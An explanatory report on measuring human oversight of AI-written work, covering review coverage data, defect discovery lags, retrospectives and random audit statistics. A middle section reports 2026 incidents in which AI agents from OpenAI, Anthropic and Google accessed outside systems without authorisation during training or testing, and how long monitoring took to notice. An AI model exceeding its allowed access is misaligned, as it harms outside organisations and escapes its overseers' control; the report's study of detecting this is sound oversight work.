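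LinearB, a competitor, published figures from 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers in 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that, in these data, changes made by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. LinearB sells a product meant to help with this problem. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests waited only about 15% longer for a first human review. Ownership probably explains much of the difference between the two findings. Developers at that firm submitted AI-written changes and wanted them merged, whereas LinearB points out that a change from an autonomous agent may have no clear owner to press for a review. Even in the best-performing organisations in LinearB's data, 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's.

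A fourth group of researchers studied human checking by looking at what reaches users. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, AI agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25 (zero would mean not at all).

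To see how tight a limit that is, suppose output depends on AI effort A and human effort H, with equal weights and both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying AI effort by eight raises output by 26%, which is the most that any increase in AI effort can add. These figures assume, for illustration, that AI and human effort have equal weights. The estimate also covers everything people do before a release, including design and testing, so it doesn't isolate review. But it does show what a firm stands to gain by checking less, because if review is what holds releases back, a manager can get more output from the same agents by letting work through unread.

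### What developers say about their checking

None of these logs can show whether reviewers think they are doing the job properly, so somebody has to ask them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others. The company is almost certainly Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Only 9% of the people they emailed responded, and busy or annoyed reviewers may have been more or less likely to answer than others.

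Of those asked, 35% said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. This happened more often than before AI-written code for 47%, and less often for 19%. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". These results are more believable because they run against the commercial interest of Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

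By contrast, the developers reported no clear change in how often a pull request they had wanted to review was merged without them. At this company, the pressure seems to have reduced how closely people read pull requests more than how often they get to read them. The study by He and colleagues found declines in both.

Some 82% of respondents had used AI to help with reviewing, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to use AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes keeping up harder. Among those asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had lowered it. Nobody compared these impressions with the number of faults the reviewers found.

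Industry surveys address more directly whether people check AI-written code, but their results appear to conflict. LeadDev, which runs conferences and publishes for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still manually review most or all AI-generated code. Sonar, which sells code-review software, found that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but that fewer than half review it before committing it. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports the Sonar findings without giving the sample size or the exact question. Its headline is also inconsistent with those findings, because it puts the share of developers who don't check at "nearly half", but if "fewer than half" check, more than half don't.

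Both results can be true, because the questions concern different people at different stages. Developers usually commit a change before any colleague sees it. For example, a team of 100 developers might have 45 who always check the AI's code before committing it and 55 who often skip that check. Every change then goes to a colleague, and colleagues read 80% of the changes. In a survey, 45% of the developers would say they always check before committing, but all 100 could truthfully say the team reviews most of its AI-generated code.

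Two other surveys fall between these results. In a Linux Foundation report, 61% said they review code in detail before submitting it, according to TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*. Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software packages, found that 67% actively review code before deploying it, according to ITPro. Each of the four figures comes from a different sample, so together they don't show that the share of code checked rises from first draft to release. The Sonar and Linux Foundation questions are also about developers checking their own submissions, which does not count towards review coverage.

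None of these percentages is a share of code, either. Suppose nine developers make 10 AI-written changes each and check all of them, while a tenth makes 110 and checks none. A survey would find that 90% of developers always check, although only 90 of the 200 changes, or 45%, were checked. Such gaps could be common, since AI makes it easy for a few people to produce far more than the rest.

Answers to LeadDev's other questions also make the 82% weaker evidence of careful review. About 58% of respondents said they understand only the general intent of AI-generated code, and another 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 51% said that people review most or all AI-generated code but also reported that they don't follow its details themselves. Many of these respondents would be listed as reviewers in an approval log.

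Vendors' surveys agree more closely about workload. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 people who work in software development and operations, reported by IT Brew, 85% said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. BairesDev, an outsourcing firm, surveyed 705 developers in August 2026 and found that 67% spend more time checking AI output than they did a year earlier. GitLab sells tools for the stages after coding and BairesDev sells developers' time, so both benefit if customers worry about checking. But the survey answers match the logs from Chen and Stratton and from He and colleagues, who were not selling a solution to the problem.

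### Which figures are missing

Many companies couldn't supply the missing figures. In LeadDev's survey, 24% of respondents said their company tracks no measure of how well review works. More said their company tracks spending on AI models (30%) than defects found after release (22%).

All of this evidence also comes from software, where it is unusually easy to find because programmers work in systems that record who wrote a change, who approved it and when. An analyst who pastes an AI-written paragraph into a report leaves no such record, and neither does the manager who skims it. For most office work, researchers would therefore need to survey people or read the documents themselves to measure even review coverage.

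| What the figure measures | Who measured it, and how | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Anthropic, from its own logs | Over 80% of merged lines | The share of those lines that a person read |
| Agents' working time | OpenAI, from its own logs | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | The hours people spend checking |
| Human interventions | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Checks that led to no intervention, and tasks nobody checked |
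| Human review and comments | He and colleagues, from one firm's logs | 68% of pull requests reviewed, 21% with a written comment | Time spent reading, and defects that reviewers missed |
| Time from submission to merge | Chen and Stratton, from Jellyfish data, via TechRadar | 10.48 days, up from 7.03 | Reviewers' working time |
| Wait for a review | LinearB, from its platform's data, via ETN | Over five times longer for agents' changes | How closely people read once the wait was over |
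| Thoroughness by the reviewer's own standard | Newman and colleagues, by survey at one company | 35% fall short at least half the time | Whether those reviews missed more defects |
| Authors' checks before committing | Sonar, by survey, via ITPro | Fewer than half of developers | The share of code they checked |
| Manual review of AI-generated code | LeadDev, by survey, via Inc. Russia | 82% say most or all of it | Logs that would confirm it |

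## Errors that escape review, and how long they stay hidden

Some defects surface within days of release and others after a year, so a company's count of the defects that escaped review in any quarter's work keeps rising long after the quarter ends. Any estimate of the escape rate (the share of all defects that escape) therefore depends on when the company counts them and on the discovery lag, the time between when an error is made and when it is found.

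A company may disclose an error some time after discovering it. Suppose an agent puts a rounding error into the invented team's billing code on 1 March, an engineer notices it on 1 June, and the company tells its customers on 1 August. The three-month discovery lag depends on how well the team checks its work. The two months between discovery and disclosure depend on how long the repair takes and how willing the company is to admit the error. Outsiders usually learn only the date of disclosure, and if they mistake it for the date of discovery, they will blame poor checking for all five months. Until 1 August, they cannot distinguish this company from one with no billing error.

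### Defect retrospectives

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies measure defects and discovery lags by going back over AI-generated work, which they call "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company could take random samples of its pull requests, its analyses of experimental data and its monitoring logs from training runs. For each output, it would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review this was
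- how much AI systems helped with the review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
- whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before production, or in production

The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, broken down by severity and level of review. Without the breakdown by severity, trivial errors that are found quickly can hide a long lag for serious ones. For example, if a team finds 95 misspelt labels after a day each and five corrupted tables after a year each, its average lag is about 19 days.

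The breakdown by level of review can mislead if reviewers choose the riskier work, as they should. Suppose the invented team looks back at 1,000 changes and counts those with a defect found after release.

| Kind of change | Reviewed | Reviewed, with a defect | Unreviewed | Unreviewed, with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 300 | 21 (7%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Low-risk | 300 | 3 (1%) | 350 | 7 (2%) |
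| All | 600 | 24 (4%) | 400 | 12 (3%) |

Reviewed changes look worse than unreviewed ones in the totals, although they did better in both risk groups. The team would therefore need to record how risky each change was, as well as how severe its defects turned out to be.

Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies. One reason is that people have to agree on what a defect is, which is relatively easy for code. With a scientific paper, reasonable people may disagree, and a fault may only come to light long after publication. If an agent drops five unusual measurements from an analysis, one statistician may call it an error and another a sensible choice. Authorship is also hard to establish when a person and an AI system each wrote part of an output, so a company may have to build tools to track who wrote what.

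Chan and colleagues suggest that more frequent defects would indicate a growing oversight gap. But they warn that current checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. A company could then find fewer defects in AI-written work because its checks miss more of them.

### Why recent work looks better than it is

Even with perfect agreement about defects, recent work has an unfair advantage because its errors have had less time to surface. Suppose escaped errors come to light at random, with the same chance of discovery each month however old they are. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. If E errors escaped and the average lag is m months, the number found after t months is

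errors found = E × (1 − e^(−t/m))

Suppose 100 errors escape every quarter and the average lag is six months. For simplicity, assume each quarter's errors are all made on one day.

| Work from | Errors that escaped | Age when counted | Found so far | Found in the first three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 12 months | 86 | 39 |
| Second quarter | 100 | 9 months | 78 | 39 |
| Third quarter | 100 | 6 months | 63 | 39 |
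| Fourth quarter | 100 | 3 months | 39 | 39 |

A manager who counts the errors found so far will see the number fall by more than half over the year, although the work has not improved.

The same bias can hide a decline in review quality. The invented team's true escape rate rose from 37% to 70% in a year. With an average lag of six months, only 55 of the 140 defects that escaped in the later quarter would have surfaced after three months. Reviewers caught 60, so the apparent escape rate would be 48%. The earlier quarter's work would by then be 15 months old, and its apparent rate would be 35%, close to the true 37%. The manager would see a rise of 13 percentage points instead of 33.

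The simplest correction is to compare batches of work at the same age, as in the last column of the table. But this ignores everything learnt later about the older batches, so the manager can compare only the errors that surface quickly.

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, uses more of the data. It treats an output with no known defect as undiscovered so far, rather than as sound. For example, the manager might have two batches of 1,000 outputs, one six months old and the other three months old, each with 100 defective outputs and the lags described above. In the batches' first three months, people find defects in 79 of the 2,000 outputs, or 3.9%. Only the older batch has been through months four to six, when people find defects in 24 of its remaining 961 outputs, or 2.5%. The share with no known defect after six months is therefore 0.961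 × 0.975, or 93.7%, so about 63 in every 1,000 outputs have a known defect by that age. To compare the batches, the manager would use their discovery rates over the same months of age.

Both methods assume that errors of the same age are equally easy to find. If newer agents make errors that take 12 months to surface on average instead of six, only 22 of 100 will appear in the first three months. A comparison at equal age would show a 44% improvement, even though just as many errors escaped. This mistake would become visible later, when the missing errors turned up.

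Errors that nobody ever finds cause a worse problem. If 200 errors escape instead of 100, but half are never found and the rest are found at the old rate, the records will be identical at every age. No analysis of discovery dates can separate these cases, so someone has to look for errors in work that nobody has reason to suspect.

### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

AI companies don't publish how long ordinary defects take to discover, but they and their critics have given dates for several security incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation during training or testing. These incidents are not typical defects in delegated work, but the companies held records of what their agents had done, so the dates show how long it took someone to notice.

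In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI made its role public the next day. The lag from the start of the attack to OpenAI's finding was short, at nine days, but Hugging Face had already noticed and announced the attack.

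An OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August in a review of past activity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. The widely reported figure of 84 days, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, combines 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the incident with 30 in which it knew but had not told the agency.

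The agency's staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and they confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agency had not detected the access in the 12 weeks before the email. Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

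*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) dates the earliest of the three incidents to April. Anthropic stopped the tests on 23 July after noticing suspicious transcripts and found all three incidents the next day, so the earliest had stayed hidden for between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic then quickly disclosed the incidents, notifying affected organisations on 27 July and publishing its account on 30 July, six days after finding them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

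Google's incident happened in May, in a test run by Irregular, the same outside firm that ran Anthropic's tests. According to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* (2026), Irregular alerted Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. Google therefore knew of the incident for about eight weeks before the public did. It argued that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. When the incident became public, Sabin (2026) wrote in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse.

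| Incident | Happened | Discovered by the AI company | Company told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
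| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | No published date | 18 September |

The lags in the last three rows mostly measure how long it took before somebody had a reason to look, and in all three cases that reason traces back to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review prompted by the attack, Anthropic began its own review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular alerted Google after the same news. If the attack had come two months later and nothing else had prompted a search, these lags would probably have been about two months longer, with the same errors and the same routine checks.

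Anthropic found the incidents within days of starting to look, which suggests they were not especially subtle. But they were rare. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a much larger search later found only one more incident, bringing the total to four. That is reassuring, although a search can find only the kinds of incident it can recognise.

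The underlying mistake, an open internet connection in Irregular's test environment, predated the incidents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor Irregular knew of the connection until late July. The lag from the first incident therefore measures how long the harm went unnoticed. The mistake itself went unnoticed for longer, and how much longer depends on when someone set up the environment.

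OpenAI has since caught one incident much faster. Mediafax reports that on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent about 15 minutes after the agent reached an outside chatbot, and a person began examining the case three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI also found similar cases that the monitoring system had rated less severe than it should have, so the 15-minute lag in this case does not show how long detection typically takes.

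The known lags will probably get longer. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI finds an incident from that month, the lag will be at least ten months. This would raise OpenAI's average discovery lag because the company had started to search properly.

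### Faulty test questions

Errors can stay hidden longer still when people use the faulty work to judge other work. The SWE-bench benchmark gives an AI model a real software fault to repair and runs tests on the result. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems that software developers had screened for quality. About 18 months later, in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. About 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark, had therefore passed the original screening.

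Better models probably helped to expose the faulty tests. When models failed most problems anyway, a test that rejected a correct answer did not stand out. As Anthropic recounts, scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, and by then faulty tests could account for a large part of the remaining failures. But an audit of frequent failures would be unlikely to find a test that accepts a wrong solution, because that test produces a success.

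### Weaker checking or subtler errors

A longer discovery lag can mean that people check less or that errors are harder to see. In a simple model, people examine a released output k times a month on average, and each examination has a chance q of revealing the error:

average lag = 1 / (k × q)

If somebody examines the output once every two months and has a one-in-three chance of noticing the error each time, the average lag is six months. It doubles to 12 months if people look half as often or are half as likely to notice the error. An organisation cannot tell from the lag alone which of these happened, so it also has to record how often people looked.

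The lag can also rise because review before release has improved. Suppose a body of work contains 50 obvious errors, which take a month on average to surface in use, and 50 subtle ones, which take a year. If nobody reviews the work, all 100 escape, with an average lag of 6.5 months. If reviewers catch 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, only 50 escape, but 40 of those are subtle, so the average lag rises to 9.8 months. A manager who watched only the lag would think that review had got worse, even though it had halved the number of escaped errors.

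Running a new check on old errors can help separate the explanations. Anthropic did this with Claude's automated review, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. A good enough reader could have seen those bugs in the code, so better checking could have stopped them before release. The other two thirds may have been subtler or depended on how the software behaved in use, and some may have been bugs that a careful person would catch but Claude misses. It would help to know how long each bug stayed hidden. If the bugs Claude caught took as long to surface as the ones it missed, the delay would be a poor measure of how subtle an error was.

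Other evidence suggests that AI-written code may contain more faults that are hard to see by reading. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems in use. Technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's code at submission, but reported more trouble once it was running, often in unusual conditions that a reviewer would struggle to foresee. According to the survey, AI-generated code introduces close to twice as many critical problems in use as human-written code that a colleague has reviewed. However, most teams surveyed also said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so some of the difference may come from the missing review rather than from subtler errors. A fair test would compare AI-written and human-written code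 that had received the same review.

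## Random deep audits

Reviewers' records leave out the defects they missed, which can take months to surface in use. An organisation can estimate the number of missed defects sooner with deep audits, in which experts slowly re-examine outputs that have passed routine checking. If the experts choose the outputs at random, they can generalise from the sample to the rest. Suppose auditors examine 300 of the invented team's 8,000 changes and find a defect in six of them. Then about 2% of all the changes, or 160, probably left a defect in the product.

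### Why suspicion is not enough

Most organisations audit work when it looks wrong. This is usually the quickest way to find defects, but it doesn't show how common they are. Suppose a monitor flags 400 of 8,000 changes made by AI agents, and auditors find defects in 40 of those. The 10% rate describes only the flagged changes, and the other 7,600 could contain no defects or hundreds. The rate would also rise if someone improved the monitor, even if the agents' work stayed the same.

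OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark covered 138 problems that models often failed, so it left open how many of the other 362 had faulty tests. If auditors had also checked a random sample of 60 of those and found no faults, they could have concluded that probably fewer than 5% of the 362 were faulty. An audit of suspicious work can therefore contribute to an estimate of the overall fault rate if auditors also randomly sample the rest.

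Without a random sample, auditors need assumptions about how the suspicious cases differ from the rest. According to *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007), the US Internal Revenue Service audits so many large corporations that it adjusts those results mathematically instead of drawing a random sample. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on that adjustment.

### From a sample to an estimate

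Auditors first need a sampling frame, which is a list of the outputs they could draw. It should include everything that went into use during the period, whether or not a person reviewed it. If agents merge some changes through a separate system and nobody adds those to the list, the estimate won't cover them. The organisation should also write down what counts as a defect before the audit starts, so that auditors can't relax the standard when they are busy.

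Someone outside the team then draws the sample with a random number generator. This should happen after the work has passed routine checking, because engineers who knew which changes would be audited would take more care with those. Auditors must also keep changes that are hard to judge, since replacing them with easier ones would probably lead them to underestimate the defect rate.

Auditors should re-examine a change without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it, who reviewed it or what the reviewer concluded, since they may check a change less carefully if a respected colleague approved it. Blinding is difficult in a small team where people recognise each other's work, so outside auditors may be better.

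Six defects in 300 outputs give an estimated defect rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Auditors would find six or more defects in only 2.5% of such samples if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and six or fewer in only 2.5% if it were at the top.

For the team's 8,000 changes, the interval runs from about 60 to about 340 defects. This is too wide to help much in choosing among the 83, 140 or 340 escaped defects that were compatible with the team's review log. If auditors examined 1,200 changes and found 24 defects, the interval would be about 1.3% to 3.0%, or 100 to 240 defects, which would rule out 83 and 340. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many audited changes.

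Auditors also miss defects, so the corrected estimate is the observed rate divided by s, the share of defects they find. If s is 80%, the estimate rises from 2% to 2.5%, and the interval becomes 0.9% to 5.4%. The organisation has to measure s separately, for instance by planting known errors in the sample or comparing what two auditors find independently.

False alarms push the estimate the other way. If auditors wrongly report a defect in a share f of the sound outputs, then

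true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With s at 80% and f at 1%, an observed rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 1.3%, half the earlier figure. When nearly all outputs are sound, even a low false-alarm rate accounts for many of the reported defects, so a second expert should confirm each defect before it counts.

The audit can also estimate the probability that reviewers detect a defect, which the review log lacks. Engineers reviewed 4,800 changes and found 60 defects. If auditors sample only those reviewed changes and estimate that 1.25% still have a defect, then another 60 escaped review, and reviewers caught about half of the defects. But a sample of 300 would contain only about four defects, so a reliable estimate would need a much larger sample.

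### Faults too rare to meet

Some outputs may be defective even if an audit of 300 finds no defects. If the true defect rate is p, a sample of n outputs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no defects. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 outputs the bound is about 1%, so the team's 8,000 changes could still contain about 80 defects. If auditors find only 80% of defects, the bound rises to 1.25%.

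Real audits can produce counts this small. Auditors checked 288 fee-for-service claims in Oklahoma's part of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and found one error, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). If every claim counts equally, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.01% to 1.9%. The state's official rate of 0.15% is a share of payments rather than claims, but it comes from the same sample. Oklahoma's rate is very probably well below the national average of 6.12%, but the sample is too small to estimate it to within a fraction of a percentage point.

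By the same rule, auditors need to sample about 3/p outputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example of a fault that occurs at rate p. A fault present once in 10,000 outputs therefore takes about 30,000 audits, and a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. The break-ins that Anthropic found in about one of every 23,500 test runs would have taken about 70,000 audits. Random audits are a good way to measure common defects, but a run of clean audits is little reassurance against a rare failure that would be disastrous even if it happened only once.

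### Drawing more from risky work

Auditors can partly get around this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and sampling the riskier ones at a higher rate. Suppose they sample 150 of the invented team's 400 payment changes and 150 of its 7,600 other changes.

| Kind of change | In use | Audited | Defects found | Defect rate | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 400 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 16 |
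| Other | 7,600 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 152 |
| All | 8,000 | 300 | 9 | 2.1% after weighting | 168 |

Dividing nine defects by 300 audits would give 3%, which is too high because payment changes make up half of the sample but only 5% of the work. Auditors have to weight each group's rate by its share of all outputs:

overall rate = Σ (N_k / N) × (x_k / n_k)

Here N_k is the number of outputs in group k, n_k the number audited and x_k the number with a defect. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 15 payment changes, too few to learn much from. Auditing more of them makes the estimate less precise for the other changes, where most of the defects are.

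Stratifying audits by risk makes rare faults easier to find if auditors know where to look. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs, but only in a high-risk group that makes up 5% of the work. Within that group it occurs once in 500 outputs, so 1,500 random audits there are as likely to catch it as 30,000 across all the work. But if the fault is in work nobody considered risky, concentrating audits on the high-risk group makes it harder to find.

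Auditors can also give each output its own chance of selection, based on a risk score, and weight the results accordingly. They then need a record of those chances. The IRS is piloting AI models that help choose returns for its random audits, but it had not finished documenting them when GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) examined the pilot. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

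### Medicare claims

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs one of the largest audits of this kind for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme reviews a stratified random sample of claims each year to determine whether Medicare paid them properly under its rules (CMS, *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*).

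For fiscal year 2025, CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) estimates that 6.55% of payments, or $28.8 billion, were improper, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. To produce this estimate, reviewers examined 37,651 claims worth about $282 million out of $440 billion in payments, or roughly one dollar in 1,560.

CMS samples more heavily where it expects improper payments. Medical equipment and supplies account for 2% of payments but 23% of the reviewed claims, and their estimated improper payment rate is 24.1%. For some services, CMS also draws more claims from providers whose profiles suggest improper billing. According to CMS, the sample of about 6,000 claims used before 2003 was large enough to estimate a national rate but too small for separate rates by type of service or provider. Raw error counts don't give the improper payment rate, partly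 because the sampling is uneven and partly because many errors affect only part of a payment. Reviewers found errors in 36% of the sampled inpatient claims from skilled nursing facilities, but the estimated improper share of payments to these facilities was 11.8%.

The rate rose to 7.32% in fiscal year 2026, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). If that estimate is about as precise as the previous one, sampling error could account for the 0.77-percentage-point rise. A team that audits 300 changes a quarter is far less able to spot a trend. If its defect count doubled from six to twelve, the team would have reason to look harder but not clear evidence that the work had got worse.

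A change in the audit standard can cause a larger jump. Medicare's rate went from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, mostly because reviewers found many more claims with insufficient documentation or no proven medical need. Doctors and hospitals are unlikely to have become more than three times worse at billing in one year, so reviewers probably became stricter. An AI company that revised its definition of a defect could cause a similar break in its figures. To compare the old and new figures, it would have to audit one sample under both definitions.

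Medicare's figure is also narrower than "errors" suggests, because it counts only improper payments, meaning those that did not meet the programme's requirements. CMS emphasises that it does not measure fraud. In 2025, missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 65% of improper payments by value. Some of the treatments behind those payments may have been justified, while a fraudulent claim with convincing paperwork could pass the audit.

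### Tax returns

The IRS began random audits in 1964 to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It stopped them after a 1988 study amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusiveness, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*. In the first round of the successor programme, the IRS selected 46,007 returns and sent nearly 90% of them to face-to-face audits. Americans filed about 130 million individual returns a year at the time, so the sample was about one in 2,800.

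Correcting for what auditors missed in these audits nearly doubled the IRS's estimate of underreported individual income tax for tax years 2014 to 2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. Trained examiners with the taxpayer's documents in front of them had therefore found only about 52% of the estimated total.

The correction uses detection controlled estimation, a statistical technique meant to account for differences in examiners' skill and experience. Roughly, if some examiners consistently find more than others in comparable returns, the difference indicates how much the others miss. But this can't reveal underreporting that all examiners miss. The IRS acknowledges that even its best examiners may not consistently detect all the underreporting in complex returns, such as those involving partnerships or offshore accounts.

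Auditing more returns would reduce the sampling error but do nothing about this problem. GAO found that the IRS had not analysed why so much went undetected. GAO also reports that by July 2025 the IRS was developing a new method for a publication due in summer 2026. In September 2026, Bell reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the agency had postponed its newest estimate.

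### Cervical smears

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer use random re-examination before they report results. US federal rules require them to rescreen at least 10% of the smears their screeners judged negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from higher-risk patients, so it combines the two kinds of sampling described above.

Rescreening a tenth of the negative smears protects few patients directly. If the second screener finds 80% of the abnormalities in the smears they examine, the laboratory catches only 8% of those the original screeners missed. Rescreening is mainly useful for estimating how often screeners miss something, and even this takes time for any one person. If a screener wrongly passes 50 abnormal smears a year, the 10% sample would include about five of them, and the second screener would find about four. For a colleague who misses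 twice as many, the second screener would find about eight. Counts this small vary so much by chance that a year's results may not show which of the two misses more. An organisation that used random audits to compare its own reviewers would have the same difficulty.

### A standard of error

In all three cases, auditors have a fairly settled standard to apply. Medicare has written rules on coverage, coding and payment. Tax examiners have the law and can check a person's stated wages against what the employer reported. Laboratories use shared categories for abnormal cells and keep the slides, and a later biopsy can often show who was right. People still disagree over individual cases, but they mostly agree on the question they are answering.

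AI work often has no clear standard for what counts as a fault, especially when it involves research judgements rather than code. An organisation could restrict its audit to faults with clear criteria, such as results that don't reproduce, citations that don't support the claim and code that breaks its specification. This would make the measured fault rate more reliable, but it would leave out errors of judgement, which may matter more. A low rate would be evidence only that the simpler faults are rare.

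### What deep audits cost

If each audit takes an expert four hours, 300 audits take 1,200 hours, or about 2.3 engineers working full time for a quarter, which is a heavy load for a small team. But the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many outputs are audited, not what share of the total they make up. If the team's output grew from 8,000 changes to 80,000, a random sample of 300 would still estimate the defect rate about as well. Deep audits can therefore keep up with growing volume when full review can't. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that sampling, in their proposed audits of people's understanding, can detect systematic failures with modest overhead.

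Cutting the sample also reduces precision less than proportionally. Medicare cut its annual sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500 starting with the 2025 reporting year, according to AAPC, a professional body for medical coders. Other things equal, that 25% cut widens the confidence interval by only about 15%.

Delay may be a bigger problem for AI work. Medicare's fiscal 2026 figure covers claims submitted between July 2024 and June 2025, and the IRS published its 2014–2016 estimate in 2022. An AI company that waited even one year would be measuring the work of agents it had probably replaced. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in AI research can also carry over into trained models, where they are expensive to fix and may not be detectable, so audits of this research are much more useful before the company starts training.

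### When auditors cannot establish the truth

Auditors assume that a competent person with enough time can tell whether an output is sound. As agents take on harder work, this will sometimes be false, so auditors should have a third verdict, "undetermined". If they find six outputs defective and 264 sound but can't decide on the remaining 30, the defect rate in the sample is between 2% and 12%. A larger sample would not narrow that range if auditors still couldn't judge one output in ten.

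Estimates of tax fraud have a similarly wide range. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts annual federal losses between $116 billion and $304 billion. GAO had to simulate undetected fraud, so the result depends on its assumptions.

Medicare counts a payment as improper if the documents don't support it. By that rule, the audit above would report a 12% defect rate. The rule encourages people to keep evidence, but it combines faulty work and work that nobody can verify into one figure. Reporting the undetermined share separately is more informative, because a rise in that share from 2% to 10% would be direct evidence that the work was becoming too hard for the experts to judge.

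However, auditors don't always know when work is too hard for them to judge. If they find a subtly wrong proof convincing, they will record it as sound, and both the measured defect rate and the undetermined share will stay low. In the example with six defects in 300 outputs, the corrected rate is 2.5% if auditors find 80% of defects but 5% if they find only 40%. If harder work halved the auditors' detection rate while the true defect rate doubled, they would still find about six defects per 300 outputs.

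## Measuring how well experts judge AI work

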